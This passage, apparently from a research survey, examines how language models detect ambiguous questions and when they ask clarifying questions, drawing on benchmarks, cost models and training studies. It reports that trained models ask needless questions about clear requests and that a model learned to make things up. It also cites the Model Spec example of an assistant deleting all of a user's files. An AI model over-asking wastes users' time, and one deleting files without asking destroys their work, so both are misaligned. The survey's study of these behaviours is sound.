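| Method | Hou and colleagues (answers from GPT-3.5) | Lee and colleagues (answers from GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking outright | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Comparing clarified versions | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| ShaQ | Not tested | 0.66 |

Comparing clarified versions did noticeably worse in the second study. Part of the gap could be chance, since with only 200 questions the first figure could easily be off by about 0.07. ShaQ's lead on AmbigQA also disappeared when GPT-5.4-mini gave the answers, with ShaQ scoring 0.64 and comparing clarified versions scoring 0.65.

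ShaQ did much better on AmbiEnt, where its AUROC was 0.78 with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.76 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No other method exceeded 0.60 with GPT-5.4-mini. The ambiguity in AmbiEnt's sentences lies in particular phrases, which suits the method. "Who played Annie?" is harder to divide up because its ambiguity comes from a missing year.

Lee and colleagues also applied ShaQ to simulated interviews between doctors and patients. In one, a patient describes phlegm as "pretty dark", and ShaQ marked those words as ambiguous. The doctor then asked whether there was blood in it. A useful detector would find ambiguities like this one, but a few chosen examples don't show how often ShaQ would agree with a doctor.

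### Looking inside the model

A model's internal vectors may carry signs of ambiguity before it writes a reply. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, looked for such signs in medical questions. They had GPT-4o make clear exam questions vaguer by removing details, using less precise words or adding mild contradictions. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

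score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the model's vector at the last token of the prompt, taken from one layer, and w and b are numbers learned from examples. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means the system should ask for more information. For instance, a question about how to treat an itchy rash scored 0.82. The score fell to 0.39 once the user explained that the rash appeared after they tried a new lotion, and that there was no swelling or fever.

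The researchers trained probes for four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using only 240 pairs of clear and vague questions from each of two collections. The probes' AUROCs on new questions ranged from 0.89 to nearly 1, while asking the models outright gave AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.83. A probe also adds very little delay, because it uses a vector the model computes anyway. Answering a question with the probe took just over a second, compared with 10 to 26 seconds for semantic entropy.

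Vague wording made the models' answers much less accurate. Qwen2.5-7B answered 48.6 per cent of the vague questions from one exam collection correctly. When the researchers replaced the questions flagged by the probe with the original versions, accuracy rose to 59.4 per cent. Across the four models and three collections, the replacements raised accuracy by 4.8 to 17.5 percentage points, with an average of 9.5. The probes flagged most of the vague questions, so these gains are a rough estimate of how much the vague wording had lowered accuracy.

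The gains don't show that the probe is a good detector, because every question in this part of the test was vague. A system with no probe that asked for more information every time would have done at least as well. The replacement also restored every detail of the exam question, while a real patient might not know their blood pressure or which symptoms matter.

### Ambiguity or just vague wording?

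The probe may be detecting the wording of the vague questions instead of their ambiguity. In one pair, the clear question describes a pregnant woman with a urinary infection in 95 words, including her age, temperature, blood pressure and pulse. The vague version has 37 words and no numbers, and asks for "the best way to help her". A classifier could separate many such pairs by counting words or looking for units of measurement, without any information about how many answers are possible.

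GPT-4o produced all the vague questions by rewriting others under the same instructions, so they may also share a style. The probes worked on an exam collection they hadn't been trained on, but GPT-4o had made its vague questions the same way. Some of GPT-4o's changes don't create ambiguity in the usual sense. One of its example rewrites describes a newborn with a very high bilirubin level "that is probably not serious", which is a contradiction rather than a question with two readings. Liu and colleagues had two people check 200 rewrites, and both judged at least 96 per cent of them ambiguous. That supports the labels but doesn't show what the probes use to predict them.

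Evidence from questions written by people is a better guide. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) trained linear probes on AmbigQA and SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on time or place. A few entries in each model's vector carried most of the information needed to identify ambiguous questions, and some of the same entries worked for both datasets. GPT-4o's writing style can't explain that result, but the probes could still be relying on topic. If questions about film casts are often ambiguous, a probe can score well by recognising that topic, and then wrongly flag a question about a film with only one version.

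A stronger test would keep the question the same and change only what comes before it. "Where is the nearest station?" is fairly clear after "My tank is empty" but still ambiguous after "It's raining". A probe that detects ambiguity should give the question a lower ambiguity score after the sentence about the tank. If the score depends only on the question's wording, it should be about the same in both cases.

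### Ambiguity in the world and for a model

A question can have several readings even if a model has learned only one of them. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned both answers has to choose between them, while one that has learned only about the 2016 film has just one answer to give.

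Tang and colleagues call the number of correct answers across all readings the question's world ambiguity. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model can give. If W(x) is the set of all correct answers to question x, the model's set is

M(x) = {y in W(x) : p(y | x) > 0}

In practice, the probability p(y | x) has to be more than negligible, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. Larger models could give more of the answers, but even the strongest model tested fell well short of giving them all on average.

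To estimate M(x), Tang and colleagues first define a valid clarified question as one with exactly one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer, but it is not a valid clarification of the question about the snake because that answer would be wrong for the original. Two clarified questions are equivalent if they have the same answer. Each correct answer therefore matches exactly one group of equivalent clarified questions, so a system can count answers instead of readings. This method ignores differences that don't affect the answer. If the police station and the radio station were in the same building, they would count as one reading of a request for the nearest station's address.

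### How CircleClar works

Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, starts with a possible answer, turns it into a clarified question, and checks whether the model gives the same answer again. It needs only the model's replies, so it works with commercial models. For the question about the snake, it works like this:

1. The model lists every answer that could be correct under some reasonable reading. It does this six times, and CircleClar combines the lists. Suppose the result is Sterling Holloway, Scarlett Johansson and Ben Kingsley, who voiced the panther in the 2016 film.
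2. For each name, the model writes a clarified question that should have only that answer, without including the name. For Holloway, it might write "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?"
3. The model answers each clarified question ten times, without seeing the name it started from.
4. CircleClar keeps a name if it is the most common answer and appears at least six times out of ten.

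Holloway and Johansson should both pass. For Kingsley, the model might write a question about the snake in the 2016 film but then answer it with Johansson, so CircleClar drops Kingsley. Because two names remain, the question is ambiguous for this model. With three names on the list, this takes 39 requests, plus more to check which answers mean the same thing.

The check can fail if the clarified question changes the subject. If the model wrote "Who voiced the panther in the 2016 film?", it would answer "Kingsley" all ten times, and the answer would pass. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible in theory but say it doesn't happen in practice, because the model writes each clarified question from both the original question and the answer. A wrong answer can also pass if the model repeats the same factual mistake every time.

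### How well it works

Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar on 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, 96 ambiguous database requests, and AmbigQA-HQ, a set of 100 ambiguous questions whose labels they corrected by hand. To find out which answers a model knew, they asked it clarified questions written by people and counted an answer as known if the model gave it at least nine times out of ten.

The table shows results for AmbigQA-HQ. The first figure is precision, the share of a method's answers that were correct and known to the model. The second is recall, the share of the known answers that the method found.

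| Model | One list of answers | Comparing clarified versions | CircleClar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 40%, 80% | 55%, 75% | 73%, 74% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60%, 75% | 69%, 76% | 82%, 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79%, 69% | 79%, 85% | 81%, 68% |

For Qwen3-30B, the check removed many false answers and few correct ones. The smaller Qwen3-4B had higher precision with CircleClar (64 per cent) than with Hou and colleagues' method (40 per cent). GPT-5.5 listed far fewer false answers, so there was little for the check to remove. Asking GPT-5.5 once for all plausible answers worked almost as well as CircleClar, scoring 68.5 compared with 68.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall.

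The same was true of 100 clear questions from AmbigQA, where the main risk is that the model invents a second answer. On the combined scale, GPT-5.5 scored 87.7 with a single list and 87.2 with CircleClar, while Qwen3-4B scored 48.7 with the list and 68.7 with CircleClar. A developer using a strong model could therefore start by asking it to list the possible answers, which takes one request instead of dozens.

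Comparing clarified versions had the highest combined score, 77.9, for GPT-5.5 on AmbigQA-HQ. But Tang and colleagues chose that method's cut-off to maximise its score for each combination of model and dataset. A developer without labelled answers couldn't do that, so the comparison favours the older method. CircleClar had the highest combined score in seven of the twelve combinations.

### Why most rival methods scored near chance

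Tang and colleagues also tested whether each method could identify the questions that were ambiguous for a given model, meaning that the model knew at least two of the answers. CircleClar did best overall. Most of the other methods scored close to chance, including INTENT-SIM and Hou and colleagues' measure of disagreement between clarified versions.

This is weaker evidence against those methods than it seems. All the questions in AmbigQA-HQ, and all the AmbigQA questions in the main test, have several correct answers. The methods therefore had to separate ambiguous questions for which the model knew several answers from those for which it knew one or none. Most of the methods were designed to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones, and a detector could do that perfectly and still score near chance here. CircleClar also had an advantage because it tests whether a model knows an answer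 in much the same way the researchers did when creating the labels.

A system can choose its reply by counting the answers that CircleClar keeps. It abstains if there are none, answers if there is one, and asks what the user meant if there are two or more. In most settings, this matched the choice implied by the model's known answers better than asking the model to choose directly. Explaining the same rule in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that models need to write down the possible answers before they can count them.

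### Readings that a model has never met

A model can't list an answer it has never learned. If its training data included nothing about the 1967 film, it won't name Sterling Holloway, however many lists it writes. CircleClar will then find only Scarlett Johansson, and the system will answer without asking. Tang and colleagues consider this the right choice, because the model has no second answer to offer. But a user who meant the 1967 film will get the wrong name without any warning.

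Sometimes a model leaves out an answer that it is able to give. GPT-5.5 missed about a third of the answers that it could give when someone else wrote the clarified question. Asking for more lists helped the GPT models on AmbigQA-HQ, but it made the Qwen models worse, because the Qwen models added more false answers than correct ones.

A model may also recognise a reading without knowing the answer to it. For example, it could know that there was a 1967 film of *The Jungle Book* but not who voiced the snake. That would be enough for it to hedge its answer or ask a clarifying question. CircleClar doesn't count such readings, because it keeps only those that the model can answer. Tang and colleagues suggest that future work measure the ability to recognise readings separately from the ability to answer them.

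## When should a model ask, and when should it answer?

A model should ask a clarifying question when answering it would be less trouble for the user than the mistakes it would prevent. Detecting ambiguity is therefore not enough to justify asking, because hardly anyone may intend the second reading. Zhang and Choi argue that the choice also depends on the stakes and on how much the user values speed over care.

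### A decision rule

Let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, so that 1 − p is the chance that the user meant something else. Suppose that a clarifying question costs the user 1 unit of time and patience, and a direct answer to the wrong reading costs 10. Stating the assumption, as in "assuming you mean the railway station", costs 0.3 because the reply is longer. If the assumption is wrong, it costs another 2, because the user has to correct it. These prices are invented, but they show how the choice works. The average costs are:

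- direct answer: 10 × (1 − p)
- answer with the assumption stated: 0.3 + 2 × (1 − p)
- clarifying question: 1

| Probability of the likeliest reading | Direct answer | Assumption stated | Question | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 1 | Direct answer |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 | Assumption stated |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.3 | 1 | Question |

The model should answer directly if the chance of a wrong reading, 1 − p, is below 3.75 per cent, ask if it is above 35 per cent, and state its assumption in between. At the lower threshold, a direct answer and a stated assumption have the same expected loss, so 10 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 2 × (1 − p), which gives 1 − p = 0.3 ÷ 8 = 0.0375. At the upper threshold, a stated assumption and a question have the same expected loss, which gives 1 − p = 0.7 ÷ 2 = 0.35.

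In the invented station example, there is a 0.6 probability that the user means a railway station. The penalty is 1 for asking and 1.1 for answering with a stated assumption, so asking is slightly better. If the user mentions an empty tank, a petrol station becomes the most likely meaning, with a probability of about 0.69. The penalty for answering with that assumption stated is about 0.92, so the model should direct the user to a petrol station and state the assumption.

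Higher stakes can lower the thresholds for both stating an assumption and asking. If mistakes are ten times as harmful (100 units of harm without a stated assumption and 20 with one), the thresholds fall to about 0.4 and 3.5 per cent, respectively. At p = 0.8, the model should then ask instead of stating its assumption. But if the harm from a mistaken stated assumption stays at 2 units because the user can still correct it, only the first threshold falls, so the model should state its assumption more often but has no more reason to ask than before.

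Asking can also demand too much of the user. A driver approaching a junction may have no time for a voice assistant's question. If the penalty for asking is more than 2.3 units, it exceeds the penalty for stating an assumption that is certain to be wrong, so the model should never ask.

Some questions have so few readings that the model can answer every reading. Suppose that each reading after the first adds 0.2 to the penalty for a reply. Giving directions to all four kinds of station then has a penalty of 0.6, which is less than the penalty for asking which kind the user wants.

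### What if the probability is wrong?

The rule assumes that the model's p is accurate, but the evidence on confidence gives little reason to expect that. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 but the model estimates 0.98. It answers directly, with an average loss of 4, when asking would have meant a loss of 1. If the true probability is 0.98 but the model estimates 0.5, it asks, with a loss of 1, when answering directly would have meant an average loss of 0.2. In these examples, overconfidence adds 3 units of loss per question and overcaution adds 0.8. Overcaution could still do more harm in total if users ask at least four clear questions for every ambiguous one.

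A model with a poor estimate of p could state its assumption every time. Its loss would be 0.14 higher than with the best choice when p is 0.98, and 0.1 higher when p is 0.6. The loss becomes large only when a question has so many readings that even the most likely one is improbable.

However, stating the assumption helps only if the user notices it. If half of users miss it and bear the full loss from a wrong answer, the average loss from a wrong assumption rises from 2 to 6. The model should then ask when the chance of a wrong reading exceeds about 12 per cent, instead of 35. How often users notice the assumption therefore matters as much as how well the model estimates p.

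The rule also treats every misreading as equally harmful, but missing an unlikely reading can do more harm than missing a likely one. If a reading has only a 2 per cent chance of being the intended one, but missing it would do 100 units of harm, a direct answer does at least 2 units of harm on average. Asking is then better if it does less harm than that, even though the direct answer would almost certainly be right.

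Finally, the rule assumes that a clarifying question leads to a correct answer, but it won't if the model doesn't know the answer or the user can't say what they meant.

### How much does a clarification help?

Zhang and Choi compared models' answers to AmbigQA questions with and without clarification. GPT-3.5 wrote the clarifying questions and the replies to them, using a list of the possible readings. In one version of the test, the intended reading was the one that matched the original dataset's answer, which favours common readings. In the other, all readings counted equally.

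| Model | Common readings favoured: without, with clarification | All readings equal: without, with clarification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 51.8%, 61.8% | 22.7%, 40.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.3%, 47.9% | 18.1%, 32.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.0%, 50.9% | 17.9%, 33.5% |

When common readings counted more than rare ones, clarifying every question produced 10 or 11 more correct answers per hundred. At the invented prices, clarifying a hundred questions costs 100 units and saves 100 to 109 units, so asking every time roughly breaks even. The gains were larger when all readings counted equally, because guessing the most common reading was then wrong more often. A system that could pick out the questions worth clarifying would do better than one that always asks.

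These gains probably overstate what real clarifying questions would have achieved, because a model without the list of readings would sometimes ask about the wrong thing. But the three models are old, and they still gave many wrong answers after clarification. Newer models know more, so they may benefit more from learning which reading the user meant, but they may also guess it correctly more often, which would make asking less useful.

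Clarification can make a model's answers worse. In a translation test with two possible translations for each ambiguous sentence, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 50 to 86 per cent but lowered the Llama 2 models' accuracy from 50 to 43 and 41 per cent. Zhang and Choi attribute the drop to Llama 2's weak translation skills.

### What does being asked cost?

How much a clarifying question burdens the user depends heavily on its quality. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), Zou and colleagues studied how people use such questions in searches. Good questions improved both performance and satisfaction, but people were better off with no question than with a poor or middling one. The penalty of 1 unit for asking therefore suits a question that distinguishes the likely readings, such as "Train, police or petrol?" The penalty should be higher for a vague question such as "Could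 you tell me more?", which also achieves less.

Some users can't yet answer a clarifying question, even a good one. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, discuss requests such as ranking essays by originality, which could refer to new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. Users may not know which they mean until they see how a system has applied the word, and they may change their minds as they go. A first attempt at a ranking can then be more useful than a question, because it gives the user something to react to.

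Holter and colleagues also point out that the same description can be clear to one user and ambiguous to another, and that too much guidance can steer people towards options they wouldn't have chosen. For example, if a clarifying question offers only a railway station and a police station, someone who wants a radio station may find it harder to say so.

OpenAI's product changes suggest that its users dislike delays. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's standard thinking time in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses. In March it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant because they could interrupt the conversation. The notes give no figures, and waiting for an answer is different from having to supply information. Still, they suggest that even the 0.3 for a stated assumption reflects a real burden on users, at least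 when the assumption is stated as a long caveat.

### When users don't know what to mention

Medical conversations show what can go wrong when a model doesn't ask. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not directly translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they liked. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than the control group.

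In about half of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. These omissions don't explain the whole gap, because people also failed to act on correct suggestions from the models. But every participant had the full description in front of them, so the models could have asked for the missing details.

Someone with a headache may not realise that a stiff neck matters, and so may not mention it. Stating an assumption helps less here than in the station example. If the model says "Assuming you have no other symptoms", the user has to decide what counts as a symptom, but if it asks "Is your neck stiff?", they know what to check. The case for asking is much stronger than in most conversations, because a missed symptom can also be dangerous.

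### Why long tasks are different

A wrong reading usually does more harm in a long autonomous task than in a one-line answer, because the model builds later work on it. If a chatbot gives directions to the wrong kind of station, the user can correct it in seconds. If an agent asked to analyse "last year's sales" uses the calendar year when the user meant the financial year, the mistake can affect every table and chart in the report. The user may not notice until the report is finished, if at all.

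Stating the assumption is also less useful, because the user may not be watching. Suppose a wrong assumption has caused a loss of 40 units by the time the user reads about it. If a question still causes a loss of 1, the agent should ask once the chance of a wrong reading exceeds 1.75 per cent. If the user has gone to lunch and the agent has to wait, a question might cause a loss of 10, which raises the threshold to about 24 per cent. An agent should therefore try to ask before it starts, while the user is still there.

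Small risks of guessing wrong also add up. If a task leaves five details open and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of guessing each one correctly, its chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so it will get at least one wrong in about two tasks out of five. Asking about all five details in one message would disrupt the user much less than asking about each one separately.

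Some actions can't be undone. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). The user probably wanted tidier icons. Moving the files into a folder could have been undone, so the assistant would have had less need to ask first.

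### What developers tell their models

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines. Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, and context alone can override them. For example, a developer whose product can't handle follow-up questions could have the model answer without asking.

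OpenAI added stricter principles for agents in September 2025. An agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and prefer actions it can reverse. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should also consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, one of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, under the new guidance, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings if it can, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. This resembles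 the decision rule, in which covering every reading is best when there are only a few.

The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That passage is mainly about a model overriding a user's judgement, for example when the user wants to send an angry email they may regret. The same objection applies when a model silently guesses what an ambiguous question means. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI lowered the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override.

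Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour it wants from its models. The January 2026 version asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. For long tasks, it recommends ways to avoid waiting, such as asking a question while continuing to work, or making clear, reversible choices. It also says that a pause is usually most worthwhile just before a destructive action.

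Anthropic has leaned more towards answering in ordinary conversation. The system prompts (standing instructions) it published for its Claude 4.5 models in 2025 told Claude to try to address an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and to avoid overwhelming the person with more than one question per reply. Claude can follow both these prompts and the constitution by answering under a stated assumption and then asking whether the assumption was right.

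None of these documents gives a number for how ambiguous a request must be before the model should ask. They use phrases such as "when appropriate" and "genuinely ambiguous", which leave the threshold to be set in training. The documents also describe what the developers want the models to do, which may differ from what the models actually do.

### Ask more often, or assume and say so?

The case for asking more often is strongest when users can't tell that the model has misread them, as when the answer is only a date or a dose. Asking also lets the user choose the intended meaning. Of the strategies Tanjim and colleagues compare, only asking makes the user fully aware of the ambiguity.

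The case for answering with a stated assumption is that most users get what they want immediately. The rest can correct the model with the same few words they would have typed in reply to a clarifying question, which every user would have had to answer.

OpenAI combined the two approaches in GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, which can show a plan at the start. The user can correct the plan while the model works, without having to answer a question first. This suits long tasks better than a note at the end, but it doesn't help users who don't read the plan.

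For short factual questions, the better default seems to be to answer and state the assumption. Stating it often takes only a few words, such as "railway" or "in the 1982 film". If such a label carries a penalty of 0.05 units instead of 0.3, the model should leave it out only when the chance of a wrong reading is below about 0.6 per cent. It is better to ask only when no reading is clearly more likely and there are too many to cover, when a mistake is hard to undo, or when the user may not know which details matter.

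This conclusion depends on users noticing a label as short as "railway". Researchers could test that by giving people a task with one intended reading and showing them an answer based on another. They could then compare how many people correct the model when the answer includes a short label for its reading, when a separate sentence states the reading, and when nothing does. If most people overlook the label, models should ask much more often.

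## Can models be trained to ask at the right time?

Training can make a language model ask for clarification much more often when a question is ambiguous, but it often makes the model ask about clear questions too. The model trained in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) asked about 87 per cent of the ambiguous questions in the paper's main test and 26 per cent of the clear ones. The training results below all come from models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and most depend on simulated users who know exactly what they want.

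### Checking for ambiguity before answering

Early attempts used prompts instead of training. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) used a series of prompts with GPT-3 models. The first prompt contained a few questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, followed by the user's question. The probability the model gave to the label "True" served as an ambiguity score. If the score was high, a second prompt had the model write a clarifying question. The model then answered based on the whole exchange.

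Kuhn and colleagues tested CLAM, a system meant to ask only about ambiguous questions, on 200 pairs of quiz questions. Each pair had a clear version, such as "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?", and an ambiguous one, such as "Where in England was she born?" A second model that could see the clear version played the user. A correct answer earned 1 point, or 0.8 if the system had asked about a clear question. CLAM asked mainly about the ambiguous questions, so it mostly avoided this penalty, unlike a system that always asked. Simply telling the models to ask about ambiguous questions helped only slightly, because they still rarely asked.

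The test made ambiguity easy to detect, since "she" refers to someone the question doesn't name. "Who played Annie?" has no such clue, and models do little better than chance when they judge directly whether AmbigQA questions are ambiguous.

### What instructions alone achieve

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) measured how much different instructions help a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. In their test, a shopper refers to an item, as in "What size is that jacket?", and the model receives a list of the items the shopper could mean. In about two thirds of the 2,483 conversations, the list has only one item. The model earns 1 point for choosing the right item, loses 1 for choosing a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks.

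| Policy | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions about asking | 26% | 52% | 78% | 0.49 |
| Always answer | 0% | 0% | 79% | 0.58 |
| Always ask once | 100% | 100% | 89% | 0.68 |
| Reason about the ambiguity first | 84% | 79% | 86% | 0.52 |
| Ask if confidence is below 0.6 | 60% | 0% | 85% | 0.65 |

The policy of always asking one question scored highest, partly because this test deducts little for each question. If the deduction had been more than about 0.17 points, the policy based on confidence would have scored higher. That policy never asked about clear requests, but it had little chance to, because each clear request had only one item on its list, so there was nothing to be unsure about.

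The 52 per cent in the first row overstates how often the model asked for needless clarification, because the scoring also counted offers to add an item to the shopper's cart or help with something else. Most of the model's questions were such offers, and very few were about which item the shopper meant.

Li and colleagues found similarly poor judgement on questions about company accounts. When they let Qwen2.5-7B choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on 33 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 41 per cent of the clear ones.

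### Scoring a question by what happens next

Because raters in ordinary preference training judge a single reply, they may undervalue clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, instead scored each reply by its eventual outcome:

1. For each question, models write six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
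2. Another model plays several users, one for each answer that annotators accepted, and replies to every clarifying question on behalf of each user.
3. A model answers each user in light of that user's reply.
4. The score of a clarifying question is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. The score of the direct answer is the share of users who wanted that answer.
5. Preference training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. If a clarifying question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

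With "Who played Annie?", there would be three users, one for each film. The direct answer "Aileen Quinn" is right for one of them, so it scores 1/3. Asking "Which year's film do you mean?" scores 1 if the model knows all three actresses, but only 1/3 if it knows only Aileen Quinn. Asking "Do you mean the film character?" probably scores 1/3 too, because all three users would say yes and get the same answer. If either question ties with the direct answer, the direct answer wins.

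The tie rule prevents only questions that help no one. A question that satisfies one more user in ten would still be preferred to the direct answer, although all ten would have to reply. The method also gives each reading equal weight, even if nearly everyone means the 1982 film. Both choices favour asking more than the decision rule for weighing drawbacks would.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AmbigQA. The scores below, from 0 to 100, compare the models' answers with the ones users wanted.

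| Base model | Direct answer | Always asks, trained on single-reply scores | Always asks, trained on outcomes | Chooses when to ask, trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 |

A model trained on outcomes asked better clarifying questions than one trained on scores for single replies. Those scores came from a model that had learned from 3.8 million ratings. Both systems always asked, so the comparison doesn't show that single-reply ratings discourage models from asking. Models that could choose whether to ask did so for about 56 to 61 per cent of users' questions, and scored only 3 to 4 points above direct answers.

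The gains from always asking are also suspiciously large on clear questions, at 12 to 15 points over direct answers, compared with 11 to 13 on ambiguous ones. A clear question has no second reading to rule out, so something else must have helped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when a question is clear. The simulated users may also have given hints, because they saw the correct answer before replying. Zhang and colleagues rejected replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without naming it. Real users usually don't know the answer, so they couldn't give such hints.

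### Other ways to reward useful questions

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B on personal requests, such as one for a pasta recipe. The model held ten conversations about each request with a simulated user whose tastes it didn't know. GPT-4, which did know them, wrote an ideal reply. The researchers kept the conversation that made this reply most probable and trained the model on it. After two rounds of this, the trained model's replies beat the original's on 72 per cent of the requests.

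When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on the questions, it became worse at answering. They solved this by also training it on its own answers at the end of each conversation. When they used GPT-4's ideal replies instead, the model learned to make things up, probably because those replies used details about the user that never came up in the conversation. Every training conversation included questions, so the model learned what to ask but saw no examples of when to answer straight away.

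*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents ACT, a method that trains a model to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. ACT requires data in which someone has already labeled whether the model should ask or answer at each point. If the model makes the wrong choice, ACT treats its reply as a bad example. If it makes the right one, ACT simulates the rest of the conversation and treats the reply as a good example only if the final answer is good enough.

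### Learning when to ask

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the trained Llama 2 model could barely tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Its decisions about whether to ask matched the annotators' labels 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for a system that asked equally often but at random. It did better at giving direct answers when a question was clear and its own answer was correct, scoring 61.9 per cent against the random system's 55.4. A separate classifier matched the labels 59.0 per cent of the time but led to slightly worse answers. The trained model may have learned when a clarification would help it answer, which isn't always when a question is ambiguous.

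Li and colleagues more directly rewarded the choice to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earns a high reward. One reward depends on the final answer and another on how much each clarifying question helps. A third adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous question, and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earns no bonus.

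These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the accounting questions. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer.

| Training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |
| Final answer and helpful questions | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
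| Final answer and asking at the right time | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| All three rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

When only the final answer was rewarded, the model's answers improved, but it still almost always guessed instead of asking. Rewarding it for asking at the right time had the biggest effect on how often it asked, with a much larger increase for ambiguous questions than for clear ones.

The size of that reward also explains some of the needless questions. If the model estimates that a user's question has probability p of being ambiguous, asking for clarification earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average and not asking earns −0.3p. Asking is therefore better when p is above one third, even before counting the other rewards. Developers could reduce needless questions by increasing the penalty for asking when the user's question is clear.

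The model asks for clarification on 26 per cent of clear questions, and only about 16 per cent of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, it would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. That share would be lower in a dataset with more ambiguous questions.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate a program that is given the item a shopper wants and always asks the most useful question. The trained model asked about every ambiguous request and no clear ones. Even 150 example conversations were nearly enough to teach this, probably because the model only had to check whether its list of items the shopper could mean contained more than one. A chatbot rarely receives such a list.

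Knowing when to stop asking was harder. After training on 150 conversations, the model chose the right item in only 33 per cent of a sample of conversations that needed at least two questions. That share rose to 71 per cent with about 11,000 training conversations, and to 88 per cent when 18,600 synthetic ones were added.

Further reinforcement learning didn't reliably improve on imitation. GRPO, a common method, rewards or penalises a whole conversation, so useful and useless questions within it get equal credit. In one of five GRPO runs, the model largely stopped asking a second question. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's method, BACE, leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a small component that chooses between a question and an answer the model has written. BACE scored 0.940, compared with 0.938 for imitation alone. In over 99 per cent of its decisions, it followed the simple rule of asking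 while more than one item remained possible.

### Questions that separate the readings

A model can ask at the right time and still get a reply that doesn't help. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The untrained model asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives the wrong figure, 131,028. The trained model asks which period the user means, the user says 2019, and the model gives the correct figure, 73,260.

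CIGAsk rewards the second kind of question by measuring how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

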